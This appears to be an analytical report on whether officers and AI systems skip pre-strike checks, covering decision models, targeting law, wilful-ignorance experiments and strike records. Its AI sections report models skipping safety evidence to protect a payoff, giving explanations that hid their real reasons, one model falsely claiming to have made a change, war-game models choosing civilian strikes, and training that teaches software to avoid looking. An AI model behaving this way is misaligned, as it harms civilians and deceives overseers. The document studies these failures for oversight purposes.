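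If looking again does no harm in itself, it cannot make the expected result worse, because the officer can always ignore what it shows. The philosopher Wheeler calls this Good's Principle, after I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Wheeler describes the supposed exceptions as cases where learning has a hidden downside. In war the downside is often obvious, as when the target escapes during the look.

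*When Is Information Sufficient for Action?* (Atkinson, Kress and Lange, 2016) models a searcher who hunts a hidden attacker and receives occasional tips about the hiding place, some of them wrong. The searcher can raid the likeliest place now or wait for another tip, at the risk that the attacker acts first. Suppose that the next tip is certain to be right, and that an attack would be as bad as a raid on the wrong place. If the attack and the tip are equally likely to come first, the searcher should raid once 50 percent sure of the place. If the tip is ten times as likely to come first, the searcher should wait unless about 91 percent sure. More reliable tips favour waiting, while a more harmful or more imminent attack favours acting. In extreme cases the best choice is "blind engagement", raiding a place at random before any tip arrives.

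In the model, no single level of confidence is always enough to justify a raid. In one example with four hiding places, the searcher should raid a place that is 32 percent likely if the other three are each well below that, but should wait if two places are each 37 percent likely. A reviewer therefore needs to know how likely the other possibilities seemed, as well as how sure the officer was.

### Doubt in the law, written as formulae

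Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, express the law's treatment of doubt in a similar form. Schmitt is a professor of international law and Schauss a US Army lawyer. Each of their four formulae multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability:

- Attackers have identified a target well enough if (value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it) > (value of the harm if the target is really civilian × probability of that harm).
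- An attack is disproportionate if the sum of (value of each civilian or civilian object × probability of harm to it) is excessive relative to (value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it).
- A precaution is not feasible if the sum of (each military cost × its probability) is excessive relative to the same sum of civilian harm.
- Attackers need not give a warning if the sum of (each military cost × its probability) is excessive relative to the sum of (each negative effect on civilians × its probability).

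The probability of achieving the desired effect has three parts. Suppose analysts are 80 percent sure that an enemy commander is in a building, and a bomb has a 70 percent chance of killing the commander there. The death would achieve only half of what the attacker hopes for, because a deputy would take over. The expected effect is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28 percent of its full value. A look at the building would change the 80 percent figure.

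"Excessive" means a significant imbalance, so a military disadvantage slightly larger than the civilian harm does not justify skipping a check. Danger to the attacker's troops counts according to its size and likelihood, but Schmitt and Schauss reject the view that any added danger makes a precaution infeasible.

They warn repeatedly against treating the formulae as deterministic calculations, which they write "would badly distort our intent", because nobody can put an exact number on a military effect or a civilian life. They mean the formulae to show which considerations bear on each other. For the same reason, they set no fixed level of certainty. Geoffrey Corn, by contrast, proposes tiers of certainty borrowed from American search-and-seizure law. Adil Haque requires at least a reasonable belief that the target is lawful, and much more certainty when the target matters little, because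 he considers killing an innocent person worse than sparing a dangerous one.

### A worked example

In an invented case, a missile launcher stands beside a house, and there is a 0.3 chance that six civilians are inside. Striking the launcher is worth 10 points, minus three for each civilian in the house. A strike is therefore worth +10 if the civilians are absent and −8 if all six are present. Holding fire is worth zero.

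Striking without another look is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−8) = 4.6, which is better than holding fire. If another look would show for certain whether the house is empty, the officer would strike only if it is, and that policy is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The look adds 2.4 points if the launcher is certain to stay.

If the target may leave, the value of looking first is 7 multiplied by the probability that the target stays. This is higher than 4.6, the value of striking immediately, as long as the risk of escape is below about 34 percent. A launcher with a 2 percent chance of leaving in any given minute reaches that limit after about 20 minutes.

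If the camera misses the civilians one time in five, there is a 0.06 chance that the officer sees an empty house and kills six people. Looking is then worth 6.52 times the chance that the launcher stays, and the limit on escape risk falls to about 29 percent, or a delay of 17 minutes. The limit also falls if a patrol has to stay in the open to watch the house. If the danger to the patrol adds an expected loss of one point, even a perfect look is worthwhile only when the escape risk is below 20 percent.

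The general rule for a perfect look is that it pays if

p × H > e × (1 − p) × B + k

where p is the chance that civilians are present, H is the net loss from a strike that hits them (8 here), e is the escape risk, B is the value of a strike that harms no civilians (10 here), and k is the cost of the danger. The left side is the loss that the look prevents and the right side is what the look costs. The rule holds as long as striking blind is better than holding fire. The table leaves out danger and shows how the limit moves with the chance that civilians are present.

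| Chance that civilians are present | Value of striking blind | Value of a perfect look if the launcher stays | Escape risk below which the look pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9 | 9 percent |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 7 | 34 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 80 percent |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 4 | any risk short of certainty |

### When unseen civilians count as zero

Now suppose the officer's estimate includes only civilians whom somebody has seen. Striking without looking then appears to be worth the full 10 points, while a perfect look is still worth at most 7, because it stops the strike three times in ten. By this estimate, looking is never worth the delay, even if the launcher has no fuel and cannot move. Yet the house contains 1.8 civilians on average (0.3 × 6).

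A low figure from a population table can have the same effect as a zero. If the table puts one person in the house, striking blind appears to be worth 10 − 3 = 7, the same as the perfect look, so any escape risk makes looking appear worse than striking blind. A table figure of 1.8 would give the correct answer.

Some readings of the law also lead to a zero. Under a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, civilian harm is "expected" only if it is more likely than not, so a 0.3 chance would not count. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, on cyber operations, thought that harm counts in full if it is expected and not at all if it is speculative. On their view, the blind strike is worth either −8 or 10. Schmitt and Schauss side with a minority who would weigh harm by its probability, which gives 4.6. They argue that using a threshold means disregarding a real risk to civilians. A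 threshold also rewards an officer for not looking, since a suspicion that nobody follows up is likely to stay below it. The same incentive would affect software trained on such a score.

### What each explanation predicts

If officers skip checks because they lack time, they would probably look less often when the target is likely to escape or when looking is dangerous. If they skip checks to avoid knowing, how often they look would probably depend on what they might find.

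As civilians become more likely, an officer who counts unseen civilians properly has more reason to look, while an officer who scores them as zero has more reason not to. For the first officer, a free and perfect look gains 0.8 points when the chance of civilians is 0.1, and 4 points when it is 0.5. For the second, the same look appears to lose 1 point at 0.1 and 5 points at 0.5.

Similarly, Atkinson and colleagues found that better sensor information makes waiting more worthwhile. Under the zero score, however, a perfect camera appears to lose 3 points and one that misses civilians one time in five appears to lose only 2.4, so an officer who wants to avoid finding civilians should prefer the worse camera.

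| If this increases | Under time pressure | Under strategic avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the target escapes | Fewer looks | Little change |
| Danger to troops from looking | Fewer looks | Little change |
| Chance that civilians are present | More looks | Fewer looks |
| Reliability of the sensor | More looks | Fewer looks |

If officers took fewer looks before strikes that fell just below the limit for a more senior officer's approval, that would also suggest avoidance. But approval takes time, so an officer chasing a fleeting target might have an honest reason to stay below the limit. The drop is better evidence of avoidance when the target cannot move.

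If headquarters creates the urgency itself by ordering more strikes than its staff can check, the pattern should be different. Checks should become rarer on busy days for both fixed and mobile targets, whether or not civilians are likely to be present.

These predictions concern many strikes, so testing them requires statistics on comparable cases. The calculation can still help assess a single strike in extreme cases. For the ammunition store in the earlier example, both costs in the formula are zero, so any real chance of finding civilians made another look worthwhile. An officer who refused it may have had a reason that is missing from the file, such as another unit's need for the drone. Otherwise, the refusal suggests carelessness or a different aim.

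### Whether lives and military advantage can share a scale

Some delegates who negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s objected that the proportionality rule requires comparing things that have no common measure. They feared that an attacker could override the protection of civilians simply by claiming a large military advantage.

The objection is serious for any exact limit, because the limit depends on the number of points per civilian, and a reviewer cannot calculate the right number. At two points instead of three, the limit in the example falls from 34 percent to 9 percent. At four points it rises to 60 percent, and at six a blind strike is worse than no strike.

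The predictions in the second table depend much less on the weight given to each civilian. As long as that weight is high enough that civilians' presence would stop the strike, looking becomes less worthwhile as the escape risk rises and more worthwhile as the chance of civilians rises. A reviewer can also work backwards from an officer's choice to the weight it implies. If the officer skipped the perfect look even though the escape risk was only 5 percent and looking was safe, the choice makes sense only if each civilian counted for less than about 1.9 points, or under a fifth of the launcher's value. The officer can then say whether that was their judgment.

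Sometimes the benefit of another look and the harm from delay can both be measured in lives. In *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models*, Chávez and Henrion (2013) tested their method on a military plan for evacuating American civilians from a country in crisis. Knowing exactly how many Americans were in the capital was worth about six lives, and knowing how fast they could reach the assembly areas was worth more than seven. A reviewer could similarly estimate how many people a launcher's missiles would kill, though the lives at stake are much harder to estimate for a command post or a bridge.

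### Whether the inputs are more than guesses

The probabilities in the evacuation model were typically the planners' subjective judgments, and those in a strike file are likely to be no better. After a strike goes wrong, an officer also has a motive to remember a high escape risk. The reviewer should therefore look for what people believed at the time and try a range of values. If the chance of civilians was between 0.1 and 0.5, the limit on escape risk lies between 9 and 80 percent. An escape risk of 5 percent does not justify skipping a safe and accurate look anywhere in that range, but a risk of 40 percent might, depending on the chance of civilians.

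Vague beliefs also weaken Good's Principle. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that his theorem does not extend to people whose beliefs are ranges instead of single numbers, at least under the plausible decision rules now available for such beliefs. An officer with only a vague idea of who was in the house could then rationally refuse a free look. This makes a refusal weaker evidence of avoidance, but does not make it lawful.

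### Whether a rational choice can still be unlawful

This calculation can give an officer a good reason to skip a check that the law requires. Suppose the launcher has a 40 percent chance of escaping. Looking first is worth 4.2 and striking without looking is worth 4.6, so the officer strikes. Under the feasibility formula, the expected military loss from looking is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the expected civilian harm is 0.3 × 18 = 5.4. The military loss is not excessive, so the check was feasible and the officer should have made it. Schmitt and Schauss add that attackers who are sure enough to attack must still use every feasible means of verification while more than speculative doubt remains.

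That duty does not require attackers to wait for certainty. Schmitt writes in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, that some doubt does not always bar an attack.

The calculation can also undervalue a look if it includes too few options. Suppose the launcher is worth 30 points instead of 10. The officer would strike even with six civilians in the house, since 30 − 18 is 12, so a look seems worth nothing. But Article 57 also requires the attacker to choose weapons and methods that reduce harm. If a smaller bomb would spare the house and still achieve 20 points, the officer could use it whenever the look found civilians. Looking first is then worth 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27, compared with 24.6 for dropping the large bomb without looking. The look is again worth 2.4 points, although the officer would strike the launcher either way.

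## Experiments on people and AI systems that can avoid information

The value-of-information model predicts how officers would act if they avoided checks on purpose, but it cannot show that anyone does. Behavioural economists have looked for this kind of avoidance in laboratory experiments with a few dollars at stake. Since 2025, researchers have run comparable experiments on AI systems.

### A free button that many people do not press

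In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) used a simple form of the dictator game, in which a chooser decides how much money both the chooser and a receiver will get. The chooser could take $6 and leave the receiver $1, or take $5 and leave the receiver $5. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 74 percent of choosers took the equal split.

In the hidden-payoff version, choosers saw what they would get but not what the receiver would get. The $6 option was equally likely to give the receiver $1 or $5, and the other option gave the receiver the other amount. Choosers could click a button to find out for free. Forty-four percent did not click, and 86 percent of those non-clickers took the $6. Among those who clicked and learned that the $6 option would leave the receiver with $1, only 25 percent took it.

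Someone who cared only about how the money was divided would have clicked, since the answer was free and could change their choice. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. Spiekermann's milder explanation is that some people think they have to be fair only when they know the consequences. People who didn't click for this reason would be following a rule they sincerely hold, like an officer who believes a harm estimate should include only confirmed civilians.

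Another version of the game added a time limit. If the chooser took too long, a computer picked one of the two outcomes at random, and the receiver could not tell whether the person or the computer had decided. Several choosers let the computer decide, although they seem to have had enough time, and selfish choices were more common than in the basic game. Some people will use a deadline as an excuse even when they could have met it. This is the laboratory result closest to an officer's claim that the target was about to leave.

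Later studies support the hidden-payoff result. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it with a double-blind experiment that controlled for other explanations. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty percent of participants avoided easily obtained information about how their actions would affect others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

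Few of the people who did not press the button would count as wilfully blind under the Global-Tech test. They thought the harmful case was only as likely as not, and they took no deliberate action to avoid learning about it.

### Separating avoidance from inattention

Some people who skip the button are probably confused or not paying attention, rather than looking for an excuse. In the hidden-payoff game, 14 percent of the non-clickers took the $5 instead of the $6. That cost them a dollar and didn't help the receiver on average, because without the information both options were worth an expected $3 to the receiver. Neither selfishness nor fairness explains that choice. Others who took the $6 may have been equally confused, but the basic design counts them as avoiders.

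The economists Christine Exley and Judd Kessler addressed this problem with control conditions that kept the game almost unchanged but removed any concern about looking selfish. People who still skipped the information in those conditions could not have been protecting their image. Exley and Kessler found that image concerns cause some avoidance, but much less than the raw rates suggest. Vu and colleagues also report evidence consistent with people seeking excuses that let them keep a good opinion of themselves. The two findings are compatible if this motive explains only part of the 40 percent.

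Experimenters can isolate the motive in several ways. Making the information free rules out expense as the reason for ignorance, although even a click takes some effort. Showing the receiver's payoff by default rules out inattention, because the chooser has to act to hide it. The equivalent in a command post would be to send the drone automatically unless someone cancels it. Vu suggests making the ethical option the default to reduce wilful ignorance, and avoiding heavy moral language, which threatens people's self-image and may encourage them to avoid the information.

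The order in which people learn things may matter too. Choosers in the original game knew their own payoff before they decided whether to look at the receiver's. Moradi and Nesterov (2017), in *First Show Me the Money*, varied which payoff was hidden and when the chooser could reveal it. Like the original choosers, targeting staff usually know what a target is worth before they ask who lives beside it.

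Another approach is to remove the selfish gain. *Wigglers and the Willing* compares how the same people divide money between themselves and someone else, between two strangers, and in a setting that lets them deny responsibility. If a person is fair between strangers but not when their own money is involved, confusion is unlikely to explain the unfairness.

An experiment by James Konow, which Spiekermann describes, shows that a personal stake can keep influencing people's decisions after it has gone. Participants each stuffed ten envelopes, but the experimenter credited some with more per envelope and told them there was no reason for the difference. The better-paid participants then divided the joint earnings and kept 59 percent on average. Next, they divided money between two strangers in the same positions, with nothing to gain themselves. They still gave more to the better-paid stranger,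 while a control group that had never had a stake divided the money equally. The better-paid participants had apparently convinced themselves that the rule that favored them was fair.

This gives a reviewer reason to be careful with an officer's later opinion of similar cases. An officer who skipped a check may sincerely think it acceptable for a colleague to skip one too. The reviewer would do better to ask officers of similar rank and training who had no part in the strike.

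### From a few dollars to a command post

The 40 percent figure describes choosers in the laboratory, and officers may avoid checks more or less often. The choosers keep the money, never learn whom they affected and face no investigation. Officers have a legal duty to verify, train for the task, and know that a mistake may kill someone. These differences should make avoidance rarer among officers. But a check in the field takes time and equipment, and its result may undo a team's work for the day.

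Officers may also have a different motive. They gain nothing personally from destroying a launcher and may believe that doing so will save lives, so choosing not to look can seem unselfish. The experiments with private payoffs did not test this situation. Spiekermann adds that convenient beliefs are easier to maintain in a group whose members share them, and a command post is such a group.

People can also interpret a rule in their own favor instead of avoiding the facts. In an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, one participant proposed how to share $10 with another. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8, or let a coin toss decide between those two splits. Among proposers, 81 percent considered the coin toss fair, compared with 51 percent of receivers. Officers who want to strike may similarly choose the most lenient meaning of "feasible" and believe that their colleagues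 share it.

People do this somewhat less when they expect disclosure. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner had 701 members of the public divide either €1,000 or €3,000 with a receiver through a German newspaper's website. When the receiver would never learn which sum was available, 14.8 percent of people with €3,000 gave €500 or less, which could pass for half of the smaller sum. That fell to 10.4 percent when the receiver would be told. By analogy, officers may behave differently if they know that a later reviewer can see which drones were free.

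In experiments, ordinary people with very little to gain sometimes avoid free information, and sometimes let time run out so that the choice is made for them. An officer might do the same, so a reviewer has reason to test the officer's explanation without presuming it false.

### Trusting the software too much

An officer may also skip a check because the software seems to have done it already. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads people to follow the system's wrong advice (errors of commission) and to fail to act because the system gave no alert (errors of omission).

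*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds per aircraft, and part of the picture was obscured. In most rounds they then received advice, which they could accept or reject. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether that adviser was well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

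The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9 percent. For rounds with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both.

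The two groups failed to follow correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These figures probably overstate their distrust, because the count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The number of rounds counted is close to the total in which the AI gave any advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that confidence in one's own first answer can look like distrust of the machine. Real distrust can also be deadly, and they cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

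The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but training may not be the cause. Cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The course director invited cadets to take the survey, and fewer than half completed it, for a tiny amount of course credit.

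More importantly for a reviewer, the experiment tested only errors of commission. Failing to request a check is usually an error of omission, which participants had no opportunity to make. They also identified each aircraft before seeing any advice, whereas targeting software often proposes the target first. The 3.9 percent figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often officers skip checks because they trust the software.

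Orders can produce the same behaviour without any bias in the individual. If procedures require staff to accept proposals above a certain confidence level, an officer who does not check is following instructions. Kahn and colleagues think this may have happened with Lavender, the Israeli system that rated Gaza's residents. They believe early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and point instead to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

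Over-trust differs from avoidance in what the officer believes. An over-trusting officer thinks the estimate is right and would probably look if the software reported uncertainty. An officer who wants to avoid knowing may decline to look even then, and may welcome software that reports no uncertainty.

### How training could teach software not to look

Training can unintentionally lead software to avoid gathering information, for example if developers reward a planning system for the military value of each strike and subtract points only for recorded civilian harm.

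In the earlier example, a launcher sits beside a house, and there is a 0.3 chance that six civilians are inside. Under this score, looking first earns 7 points on average, while striking without looking always earns 10. Early in training, the system asks for a look half the time, roughly at random, so its record includes the results of both choices.

Training then makes the choices that preceded higher scores more likely. In one simple method, each round multiplies the odds of looking by

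e^(0.1 × (average score after looking − average score without looking))

where e is about 2.718 and 0.1 is the speed of learning. The difference here is −3, so each round multiplies the odds by about 0.74. They start at 1 to 1 and fall to about 0.05 to 1 after ten rounds, when the system requests a look in only 5 percent of such cases. If unseen civilians also reduced the score, striking blind would average 4.6 and the odds of looking would rise instead.

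Real cases differ in ways the system can learn to recognise. For example, it might learn that looking near apartment blocks leads to lower scores than looking in open desert. The table shows the share of cases in which it would request a look after ten rounds, assuming the target cannot leave and the sensor makes no errors.

| Chance that civilians are present | Only recorded harm reduces the score | All expected harm reduces the score |
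|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 percent | 69 percent |
| 0.3 | 5 percent | 92 percent |
| 0.5 | under 1 percent | 98 percent |

When trained on the flawed score, the system looks least where civilians are most likely, which is the pattern expected of an officer who prefers not to know. It can learn this without any concept of a civilian, by linking certain features of a place to lower scores after looking. With enough further training, the system would rarely look anywhere, and the pattern would be harder to see. A penalty for delay would make this happen sooner.

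*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a similar failure as an instance of Goodhart's law. When developers optimise a system for a stand-in measure of a goal, the system improves the measure at the expense of the goal. In its example, the measure is the number of individually unsafe actions a filter blocks, and the goal is to complete the whole task safely.

Developers could fix the score by basing the penalty for striking any unobserved building on a realistic estimate of its occupants. They could also use casualty findings from investigations after the strike, but if the force rarely investigates, most blind strikes would still score as harmless. A simpler solution is to require a look whenever a drone is free and the target cannot move, instead of letting the trained system decide.

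This mechanism is well understood, but nobody has publicly shown that a fielded targeting system learned to avoid looks in this way.

### Language models that choose targets

The benchmark in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used 90 war simulations to test the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. In each simulation, one model played six fictional nations in a crisis over 14 turns. Each nation chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes on named types of target.

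LLaMA chose at least one strike on a purely civilian target in 66.7 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7 percent. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 such strikes per simulation, respectively, though only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically reliable. All three chose strikes on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations far more often, about 15 to 17 times per simulation, with no statistically reliable difference between the models.

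Drinkall also gave each type of civilian and dual-use target a fixed casualty value, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge counted as five deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average value of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them. These numbers are useful for comparing models but not as forecasts, because they don't account for the time of day, warnings or how many people were present.

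The benchmark measures how readily a model strikes targets already labelled as civilian. A model that picks "civilian hospital" from the list has not misidentified the target. The model cannot request a drone, wait for better information or discover that a warehouse holds families. A model that never chooses the hospital might still approve strikes on many warehouses without checking who is inside.

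### Language models that can decline to look

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gave four models that choice in a civilian setting. The models had to decide whether to deploy a product in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. They could inspect safety evidence first or skip it and deploy. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a cancelled one earned nothing. When the evidence came as a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3 percent, GPT-5.5 in 68.4 percent and o3, an older OpenAI model, in 48.3 percent.

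The models inspected much more often when the possible problem was more serious. For instance, o3 inspected 15 percent of the time when the problem was negligible and 89 percent when it was severe. The probability of a problem had much less effect. Raising it from 10 to 70 percent increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. If every problem led to a failed launch, a free and reliable inspection would be worth 150 points times the chance of a problem, which is 15 points at 10 percent and 105 points at 70 percent.

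Tafveez then tried to separate the effort of looking from the burden of knowing in 50 selected scenarios. All four models always inspected when doing so lost them no points and created no obligation. A 60-point deduction for inspecting cut the inspection rate to 72 percent for Opus, 33 percent for GPT-5.5, 32 percent for Sonnet and 18 percent for o3. Some of those refusals made sense, since inspecting would have lost 60 points for information worth 15.

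In another condition, inspection was free, but models that inspected had a duty to fix problems and risked delay or cancellation. GPT-5.5 and Opus still always inspected, Sonnet did so 90 percent of the time, and o3 only 40 percent. When Tafveez removed the threat of cancellation but kept the duty, o3 inspected 86 percent of the time. Tafveez concludes that the threat to the payoff deterred the models more than the duty did, and that this weakens the case for strategic ignorance.

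For military strikes, however, skipping a free check because it might stop the operation is close to the definition of strategic avoidance. o3's behaviour in this condition therefore looks more like avoidance than Tafveez's conclusion suggests. But opening the evidence may itself have raised the risk of cancellation, whatever the evidence contained. That risk would be a legitimate reason not to look, comparable to the chance that a target escapes. An experiment could separate this reason from avoidance by cancelling the launch only after a bad finding.

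The models' explanations were poor evidence of their reasons. Almost all described a calculation of costs and benefits, and none gave a wish not to know as the reason, though the coding rules favoured classifying explanations as cost-benefit calculations. Tafveez also changed one fact at a time in cases where a model had skipped the evidence. When the probability of a problem rose to 70 percent, over 90 percent of Sonnet's new explanations mentioned the rise, but its decision changed in only 30 percent of cases. Presenting the evidence as a named report instead of scattered records changed 48 to 80 percent of selected decisions, but the explanations often didn't mention the new format. A reviewer who finds a fluent explanation in an AI system's log should test it in the same way before relying on it.

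Some models follow verification rules reliably when the rules are explicit. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), users pressed AI agents to make a change without valid verification. Two GPT-6 models and three others never made an unverified change in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98 percent of verified requests. A small model, Ministral 3B, made or claimed to make the change in 58 of 672 conversations, usually after the user claimed authority. Ministral 8B seldom acted without verification, but it refused half of the verified requests and falsely claimed to have made the change in another 20 percent. The first five models could not decide whether verification was necessary, whereas Tafveez's models could. Explicitly requiring a check may therefore work better than leaving the choice to the system.

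*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) counted how many hidden values models uncovered before choosing among options. GPT-3.5 Turbo uncovered few, GPT-4o Mini uncovered many at high cost, and six others behaved more like people. Some models thus look at too little information even when it has no moral content, and a test for avoidance needs to account for this. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates scenarios in which an agent under deadline pressure can accept an outdated record or check the original, much like a planner with an old entry in a target database. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) investigates pressure that comes from an agent's own difficulty in completing a task, with no deadline from the user, and hypothesizes that agents then put the task ahead of safety rules.

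No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether an AI system avoids using a drone, satellite or other sensor because of what it might reveal.

### A test for sensor requests

A direct test would replay the same cases, changing one thing at a time. Each case would contain a target nomination, the records on file, a list of available sensors and a stored result for every look the decision-maker might request. The decision-maker could be a staff officer, an AI system or both together.

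To test time pressure, researchers would change only how long the target is likely to stay. They could follow *PropensityBench* (2025), which uses 11 levels of deadline pressure, from no deadline through months, hours and minutes to a deadline that has passed. To test self-created urgency, they would run a separate version in which the target stays put but staff must process 60 cases in a shift instead of 20.

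Testing avoidance is harder, because nobody can react to what a look would reveal before looking. If researchers change only the stored result, the rate of first requests should stay the same. If it changes, something else in the test case has revealed the result. To test avoidance, researchers can instead change a visible hint, such as a note that children play near the house. They can also track what happens after the first look. A decision-maker who stops when the result supports a strike, but orders another look when it doesn't, is searching for a justification to strike.

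| The only change to the case | If time was the reason | If avoidance was the reason | If over-trust was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target will stay for an hour, not five minutes | More looks | Little change | Little change |
| A note mentions children near the house | The same or more looks | Fewer looks | Little change |
| The result of a look stays out of the official estimate | Little change | More looks | Little change |
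| The software reports low confidence | Little change | Little change | More looks |

The change to the official estimate would detect only people who avoid looking because they worry about the record. Someone who avoids looking to keep a clear conscience would still not look. Another version would detect inattention by sending the drone automatically unless the decision-maker cancels it.

Large effects are fairly easy to detect. If a hint about children cut requests from 60 to 40 percent, about 95 independent decisions with the hint and 95 without would usually be enough to show it. Detecting a fall from 60 to 55 percent would take about 1,500 of each. Officers remember cases, so different officers would have to see different versions. They may also be more careful because they know someone is watching. An AI system can be given the same case thousands of times without remembering it, although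 it too may behave differently if it recognises a test.

A reviewer can replay a strike if the force has kept the exact software and data it used. Suppose the system requests a look in 300 of 1,000 runs with the original file, and in 900 of 1,000 after the reviewer deletes one reference to a nearby school. In that case, the reference made the system less likely to look, whatever its developers intended.

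## What sensor, video and strike records can show

A reviewer who cannot replay a strike relies on records that people made to run the operation, not to explain it afterwards.

| Record | Who or what makes it | What it times | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection request | Targeting staff, and the office that ranks requests | The request and the reply | Did anyone ask for a look, and who refused? |
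| Sensor-tasking log | Staff who assign drones, satellites and other sensors | Each assignment and change | Was a sensor free, and who moved it? |
| Flight track | The aircraft's navigation system | The aircraft's position | Was the aircraft close enough to see? |
| Full-motion video | The aircraft's camera | Each frame | What was in view, and for how long? |
| Chat and radio transcripts | Crews, analysts and controllers | Each message | Who knew what, and whom did they tell? |
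| Strike log | Operations centre staff | The release of each weapon | Which strike was this, and where did it land? |
| Collateral damage worksheet | Targeting analysts | Each version of the estimate | When did the estimate change, and why? |
| Database warning and override | Targeting software, and the person who responds | The alert and the response | Did the officer know of a risk? |
| AI system log | The AI system | Each input and output | What did the software propose, and what did it leave out? |

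Armed forces rarely publish how long they keep sensor, video and strike records, and practice varies even within one campaign. In November 2018, American officers were still working on the file of an April 2016 strike in Mosul. The U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022), which examined the 2019 strike at Baghuz, still had 29 hours of video to draw on almost three years later. Someone had reported possible civilian deaths from that strike immediately. But for three strikes near al-Bab, in Syria, an officer found neither video nor chat logs after only two months.

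### Requests, refusals and sensors that move

If a targeting officer asked for a drone to look at the target and another office refused, the officer was probably not trying to avoid finding out what was there. But an officer who only wants a record of having asked can make a request that is bound to fail, for example by asking two minutes before the strike. The sensor-tasking log should show what the drone did instead. The refusal is easy to defend if the drone was protecting troops under fire, but the person who refused needs to explain the decision if it flew home with hours of fuel left.

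If an officer did not request a drone, that is weaker evidence of a choice not to look, because the officer may have known that none was free. The evidence is stronger if a drone was free and the same officer usually asked for one when civilians were unlikely to be nearby.

Moving a sensor away just before a strike is the most suspicious of these signs, because it is the kind of deliberate act the wilful blindness test requires. People who worked with Talon Anvil, an American strike cell in Syria, alleged that it turned its cameras away from targets. But aircraft also move or stay away for ordinary reasons. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, describes several from a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. A gunship watching the target left because it was short of fuel, and a drone descended to make room for jets. The ground commander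 kept helicopters at a distance so the people he suspected would not hear them.

A flight track shows only where the aircraft was, so the reviewer needs the data attached to the video, which can show where the camera pointed. The reviewer also needs to know who gave the order, what reason they recorded at the time, and whether anyone had just reported civilians.

### Hours of watching in Uruzgan

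On 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were waiting for dawn to search the village of Khod when they became suspicious of vehicles travelling in the dark. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) describes how four groups of Americans tracked the vehicles for more than four hours: a drone crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida, a gunship crew and the unit on the ground. Helicopters then attacked the three vehicles, which were carrying more than 30 civilians, and killed up to 23 people.

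The analysts could not speak to the ground commander. They typed messages to the drone crew, and the pilot chose what to radio to the commander's air controller. A reviewer can therefore compare what the analysts saw with what the commander heard.

At 5:34 a.m. the analysts reported a possible weapon, and the pilot passed it on at once. They reported at least one child at 5:36 and two at 5:38. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot passed the report on as "two possible children", but the word "possible" does not appear in the messages that a sergeant later read to investigators. At 5:41, without consulting the analysts, the pilot added that the men might be using human shields.

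After 7:30 the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The pilot again answered without asking the analysts, and said they were in their early teens. The analysts agreed, then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. In another message, from about 7:10, the analysts had judged that the vehicles were too far from the troops to be moving round to attack them, but the crew never passed it on.

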